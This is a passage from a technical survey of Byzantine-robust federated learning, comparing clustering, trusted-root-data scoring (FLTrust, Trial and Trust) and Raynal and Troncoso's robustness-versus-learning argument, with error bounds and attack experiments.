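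In *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, Werner, He and colleagues (2023) had already proved a guarantee against attackers for a related method. Each participant sorts the gradients it receives into clusters and follows the average of its own cluster. To find that average, it starts from an estimate and replaces every gradient outside a certain radius with that estimate. It then averages all the gradients and repeats, so distant attackers can't pull the average towards them.

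Suppose the vectors in a cluster have the same distribution with variance σ², the cluster has k members, and the centres of different clusters are at least Δ apart. If a fraction β of all participants is malicious, the squared error of the estimated centre is at most of order

σ²/k + σ³/Δ + βσΔ.

The terms come from ordinary noise, from not knowing the clusters in advance, and from the attackers. The attackers' term grows with Δ because the method uses a larger radius when clusters are further apart. For any Δ, the last two terms add up to at least 2√β·σ², which is 0.45σ² when 5% of participants are malicious, compared with σ² for a participant who relies on its own gradient. These figures ignore constants, so the real gain could be smaller or absent.

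Larger batches reduce σ, which shrinks all three terms, so the error has no floor when data is unlimited. But the theorem requires the clusters to be well separated and β to be small relative to the cluster's share of all participants.

The condition on β matters because attackers can concentrate on one cluster. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, κ is at least 0.125. If 20 honest participants form a cluster and all 10 attackers imitate them, the attackers make up 10 of its 30 members and κ is at least 1. Choosing partners then lowers the floor only if it reduces G² by more than a factor of eight.

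### Scoring updates against trusted data

A server with some clean records of its own can evaluate updates without relying on an honest majority. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains on a small "root" dataset of about 100 examples alongside the participants. It scores each participant's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and its own, and replaces negative scores with zero. An update at 60 degrees to the server's, for example, gets a score of 0.5. The server then rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores.

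For strongly convex losses and any number of attackers, the paper proves that the trained model's distance from the best one eventually falls to at most the order of √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the size of the root dataset. Without trusted data, no such guarantee is possible once half of the participants are adversarial. But training on the root dataset alone usually gives an error of the same order, so the theorem limits the damage attackers can do without showing that the participants improve the model. It also assumes that the root data and the participants' data have the same distribution.

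Some organisations can obtain suitable root data. *FLTrust* gives the example of Google asking employees to type on its Gboard keyboard. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests using data that an institution already owns, or collecting a few samples with consent and checking them by hand. However, *FL-OA* (2026) objects that in practice root data has a different distribution from the participants' data. Ruan and colleagues leave methods that need root data out of their analysis because servers often have no clean dataset.

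Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, allow the distributions to differ. Their server holds N trusted records and calculates how much each participant's update, applied alone, would reduce the loss on them. It ignores updates that would increase this loss and gives the others weights that reflect their current and past usefulness. For convex losses and a small step size, the average squared gradient falls to about

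3δ₁ + 4ζ(N).

Here δ₁ bounds the squared difference between any honest participant's gradient and the honest average. The term ζ(N) is the error from having only N trusted records, and it shrinks roughly like 1/N. The method needs only one honest participant, but its floor does not fall when there are few attackers. Since δ₁ is at least as large as the tightest G², a robust rule with the lowest possible κ has a floor below 3δ₁ unless more than 3/7 of the participants are adversarial.

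The server could even get a better guarantee by training alone. Where the loss on its trusted records is lowest, its expected squared gradient is at most ζ(N), and the group's gradient differs from the server's by at most √δ₁. The group's squared gradient is therefore at most 2δ₁ + 2ζ(N). (This calculation assumes that the disagreement does not grow with the gradient.)

The experiments by Molodtsov and colleagues are more encouraging than the bound. Five hospitals, each with at least 10,000 records, trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in electrocardiograms. The trusted data were 100 records from a separate public dataset. The performance score was the square root of sensitivity times specificity. In one attack, 80% of the participants sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5. The new method's score fell from 0.953 without an attack to 0.946, while that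 of *FLTrust* fell from 0.952 to 0.061.

Because four of the five hospitals were malicious, the honest one had nobody to learn from. This result therefore shows protection from the attack rather than a gain from collaborating. The F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.68, which suggests that the attack caused more false alarms.

### The conflict between robustness and learning

*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that no method of filtering updates can avoid this kind of problem. It divides most existing rules into those that measure an update's distance from a reference point and those that test how the update changes the model's behaviour.

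One argument about distance is that if a participant could choose a reference point and threshold that would accept every helpful update and reject every harmful one, it could build a good model alone by searching for vectors that pass the test. A participant that still has something to learn must therefore accept some harmful updates. A higher threshold speeds up learning but also lets attackers move the model further in each round.

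Raynal and Troncoso tested this on MNIST with self-centred clipping, 18 honest participants and 2 attackers. With a threshold of 0.5, the participants learned almost nothing in 50 epochs (passes through the data), and the attackers hardly moved the participants' models. Raising the threshold to 5 let the participants learn quickly when nobody attacked, but it also let attackers push the participants' models almost all the way to a chosen target.

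In another test, ten participants, two of them malicious, trained models to predict diabetes. Under attack, the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Their 32% error rate matched the best result of the study being reproduced, but it looked acceptable only because most patients did not have the disease.

Rules that test behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a participant can test updates only on its own data. Participants with little data have the most to gain from others' updates but make the most mistakes when judging them. In an MNIST experiment without attackers, a participant with a tenth of the training data accepted 32% to 37% of the updates that were harmful when measured on the whole dataset. A server with its own test data faced the same trade-off.

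The argument about distance rules out perfect filtering, but robust aggregation only has to limit the damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 participants with identical distributions, 100 of them adversarial, pooling with the trimmed mean reduced the error from 0.1 to about 0.013. One attacker may be able to move the model as far as one honest participant can, but honest participants outnumber attackers nine to one. Small manipulations also do not add up indefinitely if honest gradients pull the model back more strongly the further it drifts. The objection is most serious when there are many attackers or honest participants differ greatly, which is also when κG² is large.

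Robust representation learning still relies on distances, so attackers can manipulate each update. But if one representation fits every participant, the honest gradients become more alike as training approaches it, and malicious gradients can differ less from them without standing out. Attackers can then do less and the model can learn less, as Raynal and Troncoso's argument implies, but this does little harm because little remains to be learned. The proof covers only average errors, so it does not rule out a backdoor that changes the model's output on a few inputs.

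The objection applies almost fully when participants choose partners by comparing gradients with their own, because those with the noisiest gradients need the most help and are the worst judges of who can provide it. The clustering method of Werner and colleagues partly avoids this problem because a participant locates the cluster's centre using the other members' vectors as well as its own, but the method then depends on the cluster having enough honest members.

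For trusted data, the objection fits the theorems, since neither guarantee improves on what the server could achieve alone. It is less convincing in practice, because judging a given model takes far less data than training one. With a hundred records, the server can estimate a fixed model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however many parameters the model has. Raynal and Troncoso's argument about behaviour relies on the much stronger requirement that the data represent the distribution well enough to judge every possible model. In the heart-rhythm experiment, the server's 100 records were enough to identify harmful updates, though probably too few to train a good network.

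This advantage weakens when the server uses the same trusted records in every round, because the model comes to depend on them. Molodtsov and colleagues found that the convergence proof for Zeno, an earlier scoring method, wrongly assumes that the loss on these records is an unbiased estimate even for a model they helped select.
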